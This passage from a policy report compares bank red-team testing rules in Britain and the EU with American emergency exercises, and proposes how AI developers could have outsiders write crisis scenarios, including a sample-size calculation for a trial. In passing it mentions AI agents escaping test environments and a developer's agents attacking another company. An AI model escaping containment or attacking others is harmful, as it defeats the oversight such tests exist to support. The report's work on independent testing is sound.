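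The intelligence company might write a scenario in which criminals bribe a technician at one of the bank's suppliers. The Bank of England expects every test to consider dishonest employees and attacks through suppliers. In the invented draft about a stolen AI model, the author refused to include a dishonest engineer, saying "We trust our engineers". A bank that said this would still have to discuss the possibility with outsiders.

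The attackers, who provide the second service, turn the scenarios into a plan. The regulator then holds a three-hour workshop with everyone involved and comments on the scenarios, and the intelligence company can't finalise its reports until it has dealt with the comments. The regulator receives both the draft and final reports, and the model contract lets it ask for every other draft. If a bank pressed the company to remove a crisis, the regulator could compare the versions and ask why the crisis was missing.

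The attack phase lasts about 14 weeks. If the attackers get stuck, the control group can help them if the regulator agrees, for instance by giving them access to an internal network. The attackers record this help in their report. Without the help, a bank with one strong outer defence would learn nothing about the defences behind it.

Afterwards, the attackers tell the bank and the regulator how far they got in each scenario and what they might have achieved with more time. There is no pass or fail. The bank writes a repair plan and agrees it with the regulator, which usually tracks the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

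### Who chooses in the European Union?

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the binding technical rules, which give the bank more choice over the test than the British system does.

| Decision | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which services to test | The regulator chooses | The bank proposes and the authority approves |
| Who writes the scenarios | An accredited outside company | An outside company |
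| Which scenarios to use | The bank and the regulator both approve them | A bank employee picks at least three and the authority approves the report |
| Who attacks | An accredited outside company | Outside testers or, in limited cases, the bank's own |
| Who receives the findings | The bank, the regulator and the outside companies; the public gets an anonymised summary of all tests | The bank, the authority and the testers |

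When choosing scenarios, the employee who runs the test for the bank must consider the intelligence company's recommendation, the authority's views, the attackers' opinion of what is feasible, and the bank's size and risks. The employee could still avoid the hard scenarios. Suppose the company proposes eight scenarios, the bank would do badly in three of them, and the employee chooses three. Ten of the 56 possible selections avoid all the hard scenarios. A random choice would therefore avoid them 18% of the time, so one easy selection is weak evidence of skew. Three easy selections in a row would happen by chance only about once in 176 times, but with one test every three years, the authority would have to wait six years after the first test to see all three.

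The authority has a quicker safeguard. Its staff see all the proposed scenarios before the bank chooses, so they can ask why it rejected one. A stronger rule would let the bank pick two scenarios and have the authority draw the third at random. If the bank picked two easy ones, three of the remaining six would be hard, so the random draw would produce a hard one half the time.

The EU rules are stricter about who writes the scenarios than about who attacks. The intelligence company must always come from outside the bank, but a bank may sometimes use its own staff as attackers. These attackers must have worked for the bank, or for a technology company in its group, for at least a year. The bank has to hire outside attackers for every third test, and a team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal.

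The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats internal attackers as an exception that needs advance approval, and the most significant banks may not use them at all. Internal attackers already know what the bank can detect, which makes the test less realistic. Outsiders also bring a fresh view. If a bank does use its own staff, the ECB recommends adding an experienced outsider to manage them. An AI developer that has its own staff attack its models could also bring in such a manager at little cost.

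Under the European Commission's rules, both sides write a report after the attack. The attackers have four weeks. The defenders, who learn about the test only when the attack is over, have up to ten weeks to describe what they noticed and did. The two teams then replay the attack together. Neither report alone would show, for example, that the defenders first noticed something 37 days after the attackers copied a file.

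### Can the bank still influence the outsiders?

The outside companies are organisationally independent of the bank, but less financially independent because the bank chooses and pays them. The rules try to make up for this. In the EU, the staff who gather intelligence cannot do defence work for the bank at the same time, or provide other services that could create a conflict of interest. The bank must show the authority that a company meets the standards before hiring it, and cannot go ahead if the authority disagrees.

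In Britain, the outside companies have a duty to report a client they suspect of manipulating the test to look better. The Bank of England gives examples: leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, warning the defenders, altering the final reports, and pressing the company for a positive result. The same behavior is worth looking for in an AI exercise. But a company that reports a bank may lose that bank's business and put off other banks.

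Under TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager can invalidate a test for reasons such as foul play, a breach of secrecy or poor quality. The bank then gets no certificate, which is a serious penalty if the law requires it to undergo the test. The test manager can do this even if the outside company says nothing, but only after noticing the problem.

The intelligence companies base their scenarios on past attacks, and the Bank of England wants them to focus on what is probable rather than theoretically possible. This keeps the scenarios credible but makes it easy to leave out dangers without a precedent. The ECB therefore lets one of the selected scenarios describe an attack that nobody has seen yet, which it calls "scenario-X".

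One such scenario may be enough for a bank, because criminals have long attacked banks and left plenty of evidence. The balance should probably be different for advanced AI. Before July 2026, a scenario in which hundreds of a developer's own agents attacked another company during a test would have had to compete for the single place. Since the attack on Hugging Face, an author could include it as an ordinary evidence-based scenario.

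### What have the tests found?

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, about 36 per test. Many weaknesses were basic, such as passwords stored in spreadsheets, software without the latest security updates, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. The most common scenarios involved suppliers, dishonest insiders, and staff tricked into giving away information.

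These results show that outside attackers find real weaknesses at firms that spend heavily on security. The total counts only successes, so the attackers' failure rate is unknown. The results also don't show whether scenarios written by the firms' own staff would have found less. A firm's security team might have known about the spreadsheets for years and welcomed an official report to show the board.

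The firms rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they scored themselves above the target in all four areas, but the attackers still got in. This may suggest that the firms were overconfident, though both results may be right, because a firm can know exactly who might attack it and still have weak passwords. To check, the regulator could publish the firms' own scores next to the scores that the outside companies would have given them.

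### A looser arrangement in American emergency exercises

American emergency planners bring outsiders in earlier but leave more control with the organisation's leaders. In FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, an exercise programme starts with a workshop that sets priorities for several years. The suggested participants include businesses, charities, religious groups and advocates for people with disabilities. They could point out, for example, that an evacuation plan assumes everybody can drive.

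However, senior leaders set the priorities that guide the workshop, and the planning team keeps consulting them while it designs each exercise, so that the exercise achieves what they intended. A mayor whose decisions would come under scrutiny could steer the scenario away from them without breaking any rule. Secrecy is also lighter, because players in a tabletop exercise know that it is an exercise, and organisers such as CISA keep only the details of the scenario from them.

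The two approaches would work well together. A broad workshop is a good way to find dangers that security specialists don't think of, and an outside author backed by a regulator is harder to influence once the writing starts.

### What would this mean for an AI developer?

An AI developer could copy the British test fairly closely for security crises. An outside body would choose the subjects, such as the theft of a model or agents escaping from a test environment. Engineers would hand over network diagrams and reports of near misses, and an outside company would write the scenarios. Only two or three executives would know that a test was coming. To avoid real damage, the attackers could try to copy a worthless file stored beside the model.

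This would test whether the company can detect and stop an attack, but not whether its board would withdraw a profitable model after one. The company would need a tabletop exercise to test decisions like that. The work could be divided in the same way. An outside author would write the scenario, and a few insiders who are not playing in the exercise would check its facts. They could correct a wrong description of the company's network, but the outside body would rule on any objection that a crisis was too severe.

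An outsider can have access to a company without having a say over the scenarios. METR read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report, but Anthropic chose which nine pathways to assess. Under the EU Code, too, outside evaluators test the models while the companies write the scenarios. An outsider who works inside a developer as an embedded evaluator could know more about the company than any regulator and still have no power to add a scenario.

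For any evaluator or auditor, four details in the contract or law would settle how much say they have:

- whether they can add a scenario that the company doesn't want
- whether they see the scenarios that the company rejected
- whether they can report a deletion to somebody outside the company
- whether the company can end their contract if they do

An outsider who has the first power but lacks the last protection might use that power only once. The bank rules give most of these powers to the authority and leave the outside company in a weaker position, which is a reason to involve both.

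Other regulators divide the work differently. Operators of American nuclear plants write their own drills and send them to the regulator in advance, while the Federal Reserve writes its stress test for banks and has begun to let them comment on it. None of these regulators has tested two versions of the same exercise side by side, so choosing between their approaches still depends mostly on argument.

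### A trial that could answer the question

Researchers could compare insiders and outsiders directly. The design below is this report's own illustration and uses round numbers to show how large such a trial would have to be.

Each pair would have one employee of an organisation and one outsider. Both would get the same brief and two weeks to write a 2,000-word scenario about a crisis that could defeat the organisation's plans. They would work alone and choose their own subject. If the brief assigned everyone a stolen model, for example, the trial could not show whether insiders tend to avoid that subject.

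An editor would remove names and company jargon and put every scenario into the same format. Raters who didn't know who wrote each scenario would then score it for coverage and severity. To score coverage, they would count how many dangers the players have to deal with, using a list that other people drew up before the writing began. To score severity, they would compare the crisis with a fact sheet about the organisation's staff and defences. They would also rate plausibility, because a writer could get a high severity score by having everything fail at once. Finally, they would guess whether an insider or an outsider wrote each scenario. If they were right much more than half the time, the editing had not hidden the writers well enough.

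The number of scenarios depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A standardised difference, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, *d* = 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two separate groups, the approximate number of scenarios in each is

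*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With *d* = 0.5, this gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises it to 64. The trial would need 128 scenarios in total.

Pairing reduces the number of scenarios needed, because both authors in a pair write about the same organisation, so differences between organisations don't affect the comparison. The formula loses its factor of 2, and after the correction the trial needs about 34 pairs, or 68 scenarios. For pairs, *d* is the average difference within a pair divided by the spread of those differences. It equals the earlier *d* when the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were only 0.2, detecting the same 5-point difference would take about 53 pairs.

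These numbers are for one measure. If the researchers counted a difference in either coverage or severity as success, they would have two chances of a false alarm. Using a 2.5% threshold for each would correct for this and raise the requirement from 34 pairs to about 41.

The numbers refer to scenarios, not players. Suppose researchers had 128 people play just two scenarios, one by an insider and one by an outsider, and found the outsider's harder. They would know a lot about those two scenarios, but the outsider might be a better writer or have picked a harder subject. More players would not help, because the researchers would still have only one author of each kind.

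An example shows how much this matters. Suppose players' scores are the measure, scenarios vary in difficulty by 10 points, and players facing the same scenario vary by 20. With the same 128 players, the two designs give very different results:

| Design | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|
| One scenario per group, with 64 players each | 14.6 points |
| 64 scenarios per group, with one player each | 4.0 points |

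Even with an unlimited number of players, the first design would have a standard error of 14.1 points. The same reasoning applies to raters and authors. Ten scenarios by the same person share that person's habits, so each author should write only one.

Finding enough authors would be the hardest part. There are fewer than 34 leading AI developers, so the researchers would have to recruit several employees from each one, and the result might not hold for other companies. The researchers could also include banks, hospitals and ministries, which would answer a broader question but tell them less about AI companies.

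A difference between the groups could also have more than one cause, because insiders have both more information and more at stake. A third group, made up of outsiders who receive the same internal documents as the employees, could help to separate these causes. If this group wrote harder scenarios than outsiders without the documents, information would be the likely reason. If it also covered dangers that the employees left out, lack of information could not explain the employees' omissions. Researchers would still need interviews or early drafts to tell whether the omissions came from self-interest or habit.
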